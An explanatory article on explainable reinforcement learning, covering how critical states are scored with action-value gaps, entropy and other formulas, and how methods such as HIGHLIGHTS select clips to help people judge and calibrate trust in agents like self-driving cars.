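# Explaining an agent's policy through its critical states

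## What explaining a policy through a few states means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The agent is a program that controls something such as a car, a robot or a game character. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to make the agent's behaviour understandable to people. Most of an agent's thousands of choices hardly affect the outcome, so some methods compute which situations matter most, called critical states, and show a user what the agent does in them. Sometimes they also show what a different action would have led to. Whether a few critical states give people better-founded trust and understanding than an explanation of every action is partly a mathematical question and partly a psychological one.

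### States, policies and values

Suppose a self-driving car is heading into town and the motorway exit it needs is 500 metres ahead. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses a choice like this to introduce its method. Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, whereas a car that misses a turn in a city can often take the next one and arrive at about the same time.

Such a task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. A state is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, such as the car's position, speed and lane and the traffic around it. The actions are what the car can do in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. For example, steering towards the slip road usually puts the car on it, but a lorry may be in the way. Rewards are numbers that score each step. Here the reward can be −1 for every minute of driving, so a shorter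 trip scores higher.

A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each action. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With γ = 1, the car's return is minus the number of minutes left. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the action value, or Q-value, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, as the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows π from then on.

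If the destination is ten minutes away by this exit and staying on the motorway adds fifteen, the two action values are −10 and −25. A few kilometres earlier, on an empty road, every choice of lane had a value of about −14, so only the state just before the exit is critical. The figure of −25 includes whatever the car does after it misses the exit, so a car with a poor policy for getting back on course would have a larger gap at the same spot. Whether a state is critical therefore depends on the policy as well as the environment.

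Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities over the actions in a state: $H = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log_2 \pi(a|s)$. If the car exits or stays on with equal probability, the entropy is one bit. If it exits 99 times in 100, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. Low entropy can therefore mark a state where the policy strongly favors one action, and *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) uses it as one way to find critical states. This works only if the agent had some reason to vary its actions in other states. Training for return alone can produce a policy that picks a single action everywhere, even where the choice makes no difference, and then every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues avoided this with a training method that also rewards the agent for entropy.

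### Why users see a selection

Nobody can look at everything a policy does. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) uses a version of the arcade game Pac-Man whose maze has 1,293 locations. Pac-Man and the four ghosts can occupy these locations in about 3.6 quadrillion ways, though not all of them are reachable in play, and that count ignores which food pellets are left. A person who looked at one arrangement per second would need more than a hundred million years to see them all.

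Driving is harder still. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, point out that even an experienced driver will never have considered many of the states a self-driving car may meet, such as a tyre exploding on the car in front. They also cite research finding that users' mental models of software and robots tend to be incomplete and unstable, and that people are not good at using them to predict what the system will do. Giving users the complete logic of a policy would not solve these problems.

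People could instead watch raw footage of a self-driving car, but much of it may show the car standing in traffic, and Amir and Amir expect viewers to give up or lose attention before anything important happens. Statistics are not enough either. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles without an accident still does not know which situations it cannot handle.

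Most explanations in this field are local, meaning that they explain a single decision, such as why a self-driving car left the motorway at a particular junction. Someone choosing between two cars needs a global explanation, which covers the whole policy. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne also distinguish policy summaries from explanations of decisions by timing. A summary is given before the agent acts and describes what it is likely to do, while an explanation of a decision is given afterwards.

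A set of critical states is only one way to convey a whole policy. Saulières reviews several alternatives, including a decision tree that imitates the agent. The tree gives a readable rule for every state, but it is a separate policy and may act differently from the agent. Critical states show the agent's real behaviour, but only in a few places, so the user has to infer the rest, and no formula determines what they infer.

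A method can also combine global and local explanation. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) picks out a handful of critical states from a robot's plan (the global part) and explains the action in each (the local part).

### Selective and contrastive explanation

Much of the argument for explaining less comes from outside computer science. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good.

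One of his main findings is that people select one or two causes of an event from a list that may be endless. They rarely expect the complete cause, and cognitive biases influence which causes they pick.

He also found that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P happened rather than Q. P is the fact, and Q, the foil, is what the person expected instead. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is switching on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. "Why did the car leave the motorway here?" has the same ambiguity. The fifteen-minute delay explains why the car did not stay on, but not why it ignored the previous exit.

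A contrast makes the explainer's work easier. *Explainable AI* (2017), a companion paper to Miller's review, cites the philosopher Peter Lipton for the point that one only has to understand the difference between two cases, not every cause of either. But people often leave the foil, the alternative they have in mind, unsaid. Using "not-P" as the default foil doesn't help, because Lipton showed that answering "Why P rather than not-P?" means giving all the causes of P again. Planning researchers use a different default, described in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), where the foil can be any plan that would make sense given what the user believes about the robot. A score that compares the best action with the worst makes the worst action the foil, even if the user never considered it. Near the exit, the worst action could be steering into the barrier, which no passenger had in mind.

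Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that all why-questions have a foil. They think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity about how it fits into the world, and that answering such a question requires an unbroken causal chain. A new user who wonders how the car drives at all may be asking this kind of question, and a few contrasts at critical states would not answer it well.

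Miller's evidence on selection also concerns which *causes* of an event people want to hear, whereas critical-state methods select among *events*. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* moves from one to the other by calling both selectiveness. The step is plausible, but the social science does not establish it, since a passenger who wants only two reasons for one manoeuvre might still want to see twenty manoeuvres.

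### From teaching agents to informing people

The measure used to choose many highlights comes from Clouse's doctoral dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), where it served to help machines learn. According to Torrey and Taylor, Clouse used the difference between the highest and lowest action values in a state as a sign of how confident a learner was. When the difference was small, the learner was unsure which action was best, so it asked its teacher for help.

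Torrey and Taylor interpreted the same number differently. They limited how many times their teacher, itself a trained agent, could advise a student, mainly because they hoped to use the approach with human students one day and expected them to have limited patience. They observed that games have calm and tense moments and that advice is worth more in the tense ones, so the teacher gave advice where the difference between its own action values was *large*.

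*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) tested both readings in Pac-Man. Under one rule the student asked for help when its difference fell below 30, and under another when it rose above 50. Neither did as well as a teacher that watched constantly and corrected the student's mistakes only in important states. After 200 training games, students of that teacher averaged about 3,056 points, against 2,688 under the next best strategy. Saving limited advice for high-stakes states thus helped an artificial learner, but this is still little evidence about whether seeing such states helps a human one.

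Two papers addressed that question in 2018. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, who co-wrote the 2016 study, used the measure to pick clips of Pac-Man agents and tested whether people who watched the clips could choose the better player. Huang and colleagues, a robotics group at Berkeley, had a similar idea but didn't cite the teaching papers. They tested whether seeing critical states led people to trust the right driving policy.

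Torrey and Taylor justified their measure by the fact that the teacher's values were fully learned. But a person assessing an agent usually gets states ranked by that same agent's values, which may be wrong where it matters most. If the car never learned that missing the exit is bad, the exit will not appear among its critical states. Huang and colleagues hope that the user will notice the omission and distrust the car, though they concede that this puts a considerable burden on the user.

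### Kinds of trust and understanding

Studies with users report results under the headings of trust and understanding, and both words cover several outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent | Willingness to rely on it | A passenger lets the car drive |
| Trust that an explanation is correct | Belief that it shows how the agent really behaves | She believes that the clips are representative |
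| Calibrated trust | Trust that is higher for agents and situations that deserve it and lower for those that do not | She relaxes at exits the car handles well and takes the wheel at those it tends to miss |
| Self-rated understanding | How well users say they understand | She gives herself four points out of five |
| Tested understanding | How well users choose between agents, predict them or decide when to intervene | She predicts correctly that the car will miss an exit behind a lorry |

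A passenger who watches and believes a clip of the car missing its exit rightly trusts the car less, even while trusting the explanation more. Huang and colleagues describe how people who trust a robot too little interfere unnecessarily, while people who trust it too much expect it to cope with situations it cannot handle. A rise in average trust is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. To measure how well trust is calibrated to an agent's ability, an experimenter needs agents of different quality, or a mix of situations that the agent handles well and situations where it fails.

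Ratings of understanding have a similar weakness. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that ratings measure users' opinions, not whether an explanation works for a given problem. They still see ratings and behavioural measures as complementary. Miller gives a reason to worry about using ratings alone, because an explainer who wants to win trust may do better with a convincing story than with the true cause.

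*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) gives an example of a possible test. A robot must deliver a package inside a building, and its route trades travel time against expected collisions and intrusiveness. Participants judged whether the route was the best one for a hypothetical user whose priorities came from one of 16 profiles. Because the question has a correct answer and the experimenters also measured confidence, they could identify participants who were confident but wrong. The test is still a proxy, since someone who judges a finished route correctly may be unable to predict the next one.

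### What each kind of evidence can establish

With a formal definition, anyone who has the action values and a threshold can recompute which states are critical. The definition doesn't establish that the values are accurate or how they relate to the agent's choices. Miller distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it, which means giving reasons why it is good without describing how it was made. If an agent acts by comparing action values, a large gap between those values is part of how it decided. But if it learned its policy and values side by side, as the agents of Huang and colleagues did, the gap may only justify the decision.

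Computational tests can check some of this without participants, for instance by changing the agent's action in the selected states and measuring the effect on the return. They provide evidence about fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches what drives the agent's behaviour and results. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of such tests, covers fidelity and stability. It is motivated partly by distrust of human evaluation, which is expensive and can reward persuasiveness because people favour simple explanations. But an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still teach nobody anything. Miller argues that extracting a causal chain and showing it to a person does not yet amount to explaining.

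Only experiments with people can show that users choose, predict or intervene better, and the results apply primarily to the participants, tasks and agents studied. Researchers have not agreed on how to run these experiments. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds no consensus on how to measure explainability, and notes that a user's mental model is hard to measure directly and that human judgements introduce their own biases. In that survey and in *XRL-Bench*, an "objective" evaluation involves no human judgement, while for Gyevnar and Towers an objective measure records what human participants do, so two papers can both report objective support for a method and have tested different things.

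## Formulas that score how much a state's choice matters

A criticality score gives each state a number, and the user then sees the states with the most extreme scores. Some formulas subtract the worst action value from the best, some subtract the average action value from the best, and some measure how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities across actions, without using action values. These formulas can rank the same states in opposite orders.

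### Gaps between action values

Amir and Amir score a state by the gap between its best and worst action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

In HIGHLIGHTS, a state is important if a wrong action there can greatly reduce future reward. At the motorway exit, where leaving is worth −10 and staying on is worth −25, the score is the difference, 15. On the empty road a few kilometres earlier, it is about 0. HIGHLIGHTS computes this score for every state that the agent meets in simulated runs and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

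Huang and colleagues subtract the mean instead, and call a state critical if the result exceeds a threshold *t*:

$$\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - M(s) > t, \qquad M(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q^{\pi}(s,a_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of actions. The mean, $M(s)$, is the expected return if the agent picks one action at random, with equal chances, and then carries on as usual, so the score is the expected loss in return from a single random choice. At the exit it is 7.5. Their simulated car can steer by any amount within a range, so they divide that range into 200 evenly spaced actions before taking the mean.

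*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* applies the same idea to a planner, which has an explicit model of the task and doesn't need to learn action values. A robot crosses a map of 25 numbered squares. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. Every square *s′* has a value $\rho_{s'}$, here the expected distance from that square to the destination. The impact of an action is the average of these values over the squares where the robot may end up:

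$$\omega(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a,s')\,\rho_{s'}$$

where δ is the transition probability. A state is critical if the spread between the largest and smallest impact exceeds a threshold α that the user sets. Only enabled actions count, meaning the moves that the model allows in that square.

At grid 10 the robot can move east to grid 11 or south to grid 15. The expected distances are 6.666 from grid 10 itself, 5.555 from grid 11 and 9.999 from grid 15. (The 5.555 is five moves at an average of 1.11 attempts each.) The two impacts are

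$$\omega(g_{10},\text{east}) = 0.9 \times 5.555 + 0.1 \times 6.666 \approx 5.67$$
$$\omega(g_{10},\text{south}) = 0.9 \times 9.999 + 0.1 \times 6.666 \approx 9.67$$

and the spread is 4. Since these are distances, the smaller number is the better one and the robot should go east. With α = 0, grid 10 is critical, along with grids 5, 7, 12 and 14. The robot's planned route never enters grid 14, where a move west leads to a dead end. The planner can score it anyway because it has values for the whole map, whereas HIGHLIGHTS would score it only if the robot happened to go there.

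The impact formula averages the values of the next squares and leaves out the penalty for the move itself. This makes no difference on this map because every attempt carries the same penalty. If moving south carried an extra penalty, the spread would leave it out, but an ordinary action value would include it.

### Two states that the formulas rank differently

In a state with two actions, the mean value lies halfway between the best and the worst. The best-minus-mean score is therefore half the best-minus-worst score, so both formulas rank such states in the same order. The rankings can differ when states have three or more actions.

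Suppose the action values are (10, 9, 0) in state A and (10, 4, 4) in state B. State A has two good actions and one disastrous one, while B has one good action and two mediocre ones. To compute an entropy we also need a policy. A common choice is the softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/T}$. A higher temperature *T* makes the probabilities more even. At *T* = 1, the probabilities in A are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003, and in B the agent picks the best action more than 99% of the time. The entropies below use the natural logarithm, so they are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

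| Score | State A (10, 9, 0) | State B (10, 4, 4) | More critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 10 | 6 | A |
| Best minus mean | 3.67 | 4 | B |
| Variance of the action values | 20.2 | 8 | A |
| Softmax entropy, low means critical | 0.58 | 0.03 | B |

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020) proposed the variance in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*. They use it mainly to speed up learning, by having the agent mostly stop experimenting in states where the variance is high. Squaring the differences gives the zero in state A a lot of weight, so the variance ranks the states in the same order as best minus worst.

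The right order depends on what the user needs to know. In A, the agent does well as long as it avoids one action, and a user who worries about disasters will want to see that it avoids that action. In B, the agent has to find the single good action, which is a better test of skill. A summary built with one formula could leave out states that the other ranks highest.

The best-minus-mean score also depends on how the designer divides up the actions. If the good action in B is "turn left", and the designer splits it into a gentle and a sharp left turn that work equally well, the values become (10, 10, 4, 4). The mean rises to 7, so the score falls from 4 to 3 and B ranks below A, although the task has not changed. The best-minus-worst score is still 6.

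### Why an entropy score needs a special kind of training

Under Huang and colleagues' other definition, a state is critical if the policy's entropy there falls below a threshold. This definition needs no action values, so it also works for agents that learn only a policy. But an agent trained only to maximize return may always choose the left lane on the empty road, even though every lane there is worth −14. Its entropy there is then zero, as it is at the exit, so the score cannot distinguish the two states.

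Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the method that Huang and colleagues use to avoid this, adds a bonus for randomness. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_t + \alpha H_t\right)\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy in the state at that step, and α, unrelated to the planner's threshold, sets how much entropy is worth in units of reward. For a single choice with fixed action values, the best solution to this trade-off is the softmax with temperature α. With α = 1 and two lanes, choosing evenly earns a bonus of 0.69 and costs nothing. At the exit a coin flip would earn the same 0.69 but cost 7.5 minutes on average, so the agent leaves the motorway almost every time. Low entropy now means that randomness would have been expensive.

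Even with this training, Huang and colleagues found the best-minus-mean score more reliable in practice, because a policy can earn the entropy bonus without varying its behaviour. Their example is action clipping. If the simulator treats any steering command beyond the limit as full lock, a policy can spread its probability over many such commands, which gives high entropy even though the car does the same thing for all of them.

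### Low entropy or high entropy

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, take *high* entropy as the sign of a critical state. Their agents are language models that answer questions by searching the web, and an action is a piece of generated text such as a search query. They define the criticality of a state as the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent draws its action afresh in that state alone:

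$$C_{\pi}(s) = \mathrm{std}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s)}\left[R(\tau_{s,a'})\right]$$

Here $\tau_{s,a'}$ is the run that follows action $a'$. After $a'$, the model always generates its most probable next word, so random sampling later in the run doesn't add to the variation.

They measured this in 294 states from 70 questions. In more than half of the states, a new draw made almost no difference to the reward. In about 10%, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a standard deviation of 0.4 corresponds to a success rate of 20% or 80%, and the maximum of 0.5 corresponds to 50%. States just before the agent chose a search query or a web page tended to be more critical than states before it summarised a page or gave its answer.

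Because these repeated runs take a lot of computation, Shen and colleagues use entropy as a substitute when they choose which actions to train on. They argue that an agent is undecided where several options look plausible, and that such choices tend to matter. High-criticality states had higher entropy (p = 0.002), with an effect size, Cliff's delta, of 0.42. Leaving ties aside, a randomly drawn high-criticality state would therefore have higher entropy than a randomly drawn low-criticality one about 71% of the time. Using entropy saves computation, but it would rank the wrong state first in more than a quarter of such pairs. Some of the error probably arises because a model can word the same search in many ways, which raises the entropy without changing the result.

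Huang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues measure different things, which is why they seem to contradict each other. In the motorway example, the two choices differ by 15 minutes, so if the car exits with probability *p*, the standard deviation of its travel time is $15\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ minutes. This is 7.5 for a car that flips a coin, about 1.5 for one that exits 99 times in 100, and 0 for one that always exits. For Huang and colleagues, the exit is most clearly a critical state when the car always takes it, because the policy has a settled preference, whereas Shen and colleagues' clearest case is the coin-flipping car, because its choice is undecided and the result depends on it.

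The difference suits their purposes. Shen and colleagues want to improve an agent, and retrying a state teaches it little if it always takes the same action there. A passenger wants to know what the car will do, and an action it takes consistently is easy to show in a clip. But she would also want to know if the car is equally likely to take an exit or pass it, and an entropy threshold like Huang and colleagues' would leave that state out. A score based on the gap between action values includes the exit whether the car's choice there is consistent or random. If the entropy were shown next to the clip, she could then see whether the car always acts that way there.

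High entropy is not the only thing that can pass for a critical choice. A varied outcome can too. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, studied language models that call software tools, in tests that withhold a necessary tool until the next turn. In one group of runs the model responded the same way every time before the tool arrived: it declined and called nothing. The reward still swung between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.477, because of what happened later. They separate the two sources of variation with a standard identity:

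$$\mathrm{Var}(z|x) = \mathrm{Var}_a\,Q(x,a) + \mathbb{E}_a\,\mathrm{Var}(z|x,a)$$

where *z* is the reward, *x* the situation and $Q(x,a)$ the average reward after action *a*. Only the first term on the right measures how much the choice matters. To estimate it, they draw several actions in the same situation, and then run the continuation several times for each action. For one model the first term was 0.0267 just after the missing tool arrived and 0.0103 just before. Training the model's response after the arrival doubled its accuracy from 14% to 28%, whereas training the earlier response lowered it to 9.5%.

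This identity weights each action by how often the agent takes it, which changes the comparison of states A and B. With the softmax probabilities, the standard deviation of the action values is about 0.45 in A and 0.42 in B. The disastrous action in A hardly counts any more because the agent almost never takes it.

### Closeness to the goal

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) argue in *Know your Trajectory* that the best-minus-worst gap ignores how decisive the agent is. In their view, a state is less critical when the policy spreads its probability over several good actions than when one action is clearly best. They therefore multiply the gap by a second factor and average the product over all the steps of a trajectory (one complete run of the agent).

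They tried several factors. One is the agent's confidence, $1 - H/\log n$ for *n* actions, which is 1 for a policy that always picks the same action and 0 for one that chooses evenly. This factor resolves their objection because it lowers the score of state A from 10 to 4.7 and that of B only from 6 to 5.8, which puts B ahead. But they finally preferred closeness to the goal, which they measure by the value of the current state relative to that of the goal state, $|V(s)/V(s_{\text{final}})|$, where $V(s)$ is the return the agent expects from state *s*. An agent that takes the best action expects 10 in both A and B, so this factor leaves A ahead and does not solve the problem of several good actions.

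As written, the ratio doesn't always measure closeness to the goal either. When the agent loses a point at every step, values are negative and approach zero near the goal. A state 70 steps away then has a larger ratio than a state one step away. The formula works as described only if values are positive and rise towards the goal.

Clifford and colleagues tested the factors by ranking runs collected throughout training and examining the top five. In LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, the top five runs by the plain gap had an average reward of 117, and all lasted until the time limit of 1,000 steps. The top five by the ratio had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps on average. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm as fast as possible, the difference was small, at 68.8 steps against 70. The researchers also tried a more natural measure of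 closeness, which rescales the state's value to lie between 0 and 1. In LunarLander, the top runs by this measure had an average reward of only 121 and again lasted 1,000 steps. The gain therefore seems to depend on the particular ratio and may have little to do with closeness to the goal in general.

A method also scores better on this test if it finds successful runs, which a score that favours high-value states will tend to do. But a user deciding whether to trust an agent needs to see its failures as well. Clifford and colleagues concede that for a fully trained agent, most runs are nearly identical in quality and the ranking explains less. They suggest looking instead for the few critical states within a single run.

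### Choices between strategies

A choice can also be worth explaining when all the options are equally good. Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied tasks in which a person and a robot must settle on the same plan. In one task, two players collect treasures behind doors, and one player must stand on a button to keep a door open while the other collects the treasure. Agreeing on the order matters more than which player goes first.

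They group the possible plans into *k* strategies and call a state strategy-critical if the robot would act very differently under different strategies:

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} D_{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|s,z_i)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s,z_j)\right) > t$$

where $z_i$ is a strategy and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the robot goes left with probability 0.9 under one strategy and 0.1 under the other, the average is about 0.88 nats. If it acts identically under both, the average is 0. The states that this formula found were mostly branching points, where the two players were just about to commit to one plan.

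The formula doesn't use action values, so it can rank states in the opposite order from a value gap. Where two equally fast routes divide, the strategy score is high but the value gap is zero. On a narrow bridge where every strategy requires going straight ahead, the strategy score is zero but the value gap is large, because a wrong step would be fatal. The formula also fails for deterministic policies, because the divergence is infinite if one strategy requires an action that the other never takes.

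### Absurd actions

Amir and Amir acknowledge that best minus worst may make little sense when an agent has many possible actions, since it will never consider the worst one. Suppose the car can also stop dead in the middle of the motorway, which has a value of −100 in every state. The score of the exit rises from 15 to 90 and that of the empty road from about 0 to 86, so two very different states look almost equally critical. If every state contains an action with the same very low value *c*, the score is the best action value minus *c*, so it ranks states by how well the agent is doing rather than by how much its choice matters.

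Using the mean reduces the effect but does not remove it. With the emergency stop included, the best-minus-mean score is 35 at the exit and about 29 on an empty two-lane road. Softmax entropy hardly changes, because the policy gives the emergency stop almost no probability.

Some bad actions are dangerous, so ignoring them isn't a solution. Suppose 10 of the car's 200 steering actions lead to a crash with a 100-point penalty and the rest are harmless. Best minus worst is 100, and best minus mean is only 5. If 190 of the 200 lead to a crash, the scores are 100 and 95. Best minus mean is higher when fewer actions are safe, but it is low when only a few actions are catastrophic.

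Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, restrict the comparison to mistakes that the agent might plausibly make. They work with robot arms that learn by copying human demonstrations. Their score compares the demonstrated action $\pi_E(s)$ with slightly disturbed versions of it:

$$C_{\epsilon}(s) = \max_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon_j} \bar{Q}(s, \pi_E(s)+\delta) - \bar{Q}(s, \pi_E(s))$$

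Each component of the disturbance δ must stay within a small limit ε. The value $\bar{Q}$ runs from −1 for certain success to 0 for failure, so a higher value is worse. It is estimated by training a second policy, an adversary, to make the robot fail by disturbing its actions within these limits.

In a task where the robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, this score peaked just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle. A small error there makes the hammer fall. Best minus mean and the variance of the action values both missed this phase and peaked later, when the robot was in contact with objects. That comparison comes from a single demonstration, but Ciftci and colleagues also used each score to decide which states a new robot policy should practise most. Across four simulated tasks, the average success rate was 61.5% with their score, 49.2% with the variance,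 46% with best minus mean and 48.5% with no weighting. Their score gave no improvement on the peg insertion task.

The researchers chose the limit ε themselves, using 0.20 for the hammer task and 0.005 for the other three, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1. A small limit rules out deliberate alternatives, such as taking a different route, which users often want to ask about.

### Reward scale and thresholds

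If a designer counts the car's travel time in seconds instead of minutes, the gap at the exit goes from 15 to 900. The order of the states stays the same, but the exit now exceeds a threshold of 20 that it fell below before. Raw scores are therefore not comparable between agents that learned from different rewards.

Entropy is more sensitive to scale, because rescaling the values can change the order in which states are ranked. Dividing all the values in states A and B by ten changes the softmax entropies at temperature 1 to 1.02 in A and 1.05 in B. State A, which previously had much higher entropy than B, now has slightly lower entropy and counts as more critical. Making α ten times larger has the same effect on the softmax. In the method of Huang and colleagues, the designer's choice of α can therefore determine which states count as critical, even when the task is unchanged.

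The score also depends on the discount factor γ. A loss of 100 points that comes 50 steps after the decision reduces the action value by only about 0.5 when γ = 0.9, but by about 60 when γ = 0.99. A decision with serious but late consequences can therefore get a low score when γ is low.

None of the formulas comes with a principled threshold. Setting α = 0 works on the robot's map because a planner can calculate exactly whether two moves are equivalent. With learned values, two actions almost never have the same estimate, so a threshold of zero would make nearly every state critical. In their main study, Huang and colleagues selected the highest-scoring 10% of 10,000 recorded time steps. This avoids the problem of units, but it yields 1,000 critical states for any policy, even if the car spent the whole time on an empty road. The user cannot tell from the selection whether the agent faced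 many serious decisions or none.

Before comparing different scores, Ciftci and colleagues standardise each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes the scores comparable in shape, but each is still relative to the data it came from. They do, however, compare different versions of one task directly, because a single set of learned values covers them all. When they ranked several models of tap by average score, those with broad handles that tolerate an imprecise grip came out as easy, and those that need a precise grip came out as hard.

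### Values that the agent has learned badly or not at all

Most of these scores use the agent's own estimates, and errors in those estimates produce gaps even between equally good actions. Suppose that four actions are equally good and that the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The highest and lowest estimates will then differ by about 2σ on average. With 200 actions, even the best-minus-mean score averages about 2.7σ (less if neighbouring steering angles have similar errors, as they probably do). A method that picks the highest-scoring states out of thousands will tend to pick the states with the largest errors.

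The estimates are also likely to be least accurate for the actions that matter most to the score, because a trained agent rarely takes its worst action and so has little experience of the result. Ciftci and colleagues similarly criticize best minus mean and the variance for requiring accurate values for every possible action, while their own score needs accuracy only near the actions the robot takes. Amir and Amir suspect that highlights of their less-trained Pac-Man agents were less useful partly because those agents had less accurate values.

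A low score can accurately reflect an agent's lack of skill. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a chance for a three-point shot in basketball is less critical for a novice than for a professional, since the novice will probably miss. The novice's score will rise as the player improves. Because of such low scores, a summary of a weak agent may leave out the opportunities that a person would use to judge it.

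Errors in the learned values can affect the summary in different ways. Suppose the car has swapped the two values at the exit, so that it values staying on at −10 and leaving at −25. The gap is still 15, so the exit appears in the summary and the user watches the car drive past it. Huang and colleagues call this an incorrect-action critical state. If instead the car never learned that missing the exit is bad, the summary leaves the exit out. This is a false negative, a state that a person considers critical but that does not score as critical for the agent. There are also false positives, as when a car treats slowing down as critical although the vehicle in front is still far away.

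Huang and colleagues think a false negative can still be useful to an attentive user. If she has seen and approved the car's behaviour at red lights but has seen no examples with jaywalkers, she should take the wheel when one steps out. But she cannot tell whether jaywalkers are missing because the agent hasn't learned the danger or because a set of ten or so examples had no room for them.

The score can also come from a source other than the agent being explained. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, which would help if the agents have different blind spots but not if they all trained in a simulator without pedestrians. In Spielberg and Azaria's algorithm, a person can estimate how critical various states are, so the scores can reflect dangers the agent has not yet learned. A planner's scores come from its model of the task and are only as complete as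 that model. Shen and colleagues measure criticality by running the agent to the end of an episode and recording the actual reward, which avoids errors in the estimated values but covers only actions that the agent might take anyway. Ciftci and colleagues train an adversary to make the robot fail, and it can find weak points that do not appear in any value estimate. On a real robot, the adversary needed 50 to 150 practice runs, which they note may be difficult where failures are costly.

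## Algorithms that pick which states to show

The simplest summary of a policy is a list of the five states with the highest scores. For the self-driving car, these would probably be five frames from the approach to a single motorway exit, because the score hardly changes from one tenth of a second to the next. Even if a designer removes neighbouring frames, the list may still show only motorway exits, each a different one. A still picture of a car beside a slip road also lacks context, because it doesn't show whether the car changed lanes in good time or swerved at the last moment. Selection algorithms deal with repetition and context in different ways, and some don't select for high stakes.

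### HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir define a summary as a set of *k* clips, each showing *l* consecutive states and the agent's actions in them. In their Pac-Man experiments they used five clips of 40 states. HIGHLIGHTS builds the summary while the agent plays:

1. Run the agent in a simulator. At each step, add the state and the action to a buffer that holds the latest 40 steps, and drop the oldest step if the buffer is full.
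2. Score the state by the gap between its best and worst action values.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, start a new clip for this state. If it already has five, start one only if the new score is higher than the lowest score in the summary, and delete the clip with that lowest score.
4. Ten steps later, copy the buffer into the new clip.
5. After starting a clip, wait 50 steps before considering another state.
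6. Stop after 50 simulations.

Each full clip contains the 29 steps before the important state, the state itself and the 10 steps after it. The viewer sees 200 steps in total. HIGHLIGHTS keeps the clips in a priority queue, a data structure that makes the lowest-scoring item easy to find and remove, so it never has to store the full simulations. Amir and Amir chose this design to save time and memory, and they note that HIGHLIGHTS could run during the agent's own training with no extra overhead.

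The 50-step wait prevents clips from overlapping, but it can also leave the most important state out of the summary. Suppose the lowest score in the summary is 7 and the car reaches a state that scores 8, so HIGHLIGHTS starts a clip. Twenty steps later the car reaches a state that scores 15, but the algorithm cannot consider it because the wait is not over. The clip ended ten steps earlier, so the viewer never sees that state. This becomes less likely as the summary fills with high-scoring clips, because only states near the top of the range can then start a new one. A version that first recorded all the simulations could avoid the problem by starting with the highest score, and Amir and Amir say the algorithm is easy to adapt in this way.

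HIGHLIGHTS does not favour successes, so a clip can end with Pac-Man eating a ghost or being eaten by one. Amir and Amir compare their summaries to the videos that sports scouts use to judge players, but those videos usually show only a player's best moments.

### Removing near-duplicates

The wait separates clips in time, but two clips from different games can still show almost the same event. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant by the same researchers, therefore changes the comparison in step 3. It compares the new state with the most similar state in the summary, and replaces that state's clip only if the new state has a higher score. This requires a measure of distance between states, such as the Euclidean distance between their lists of features.

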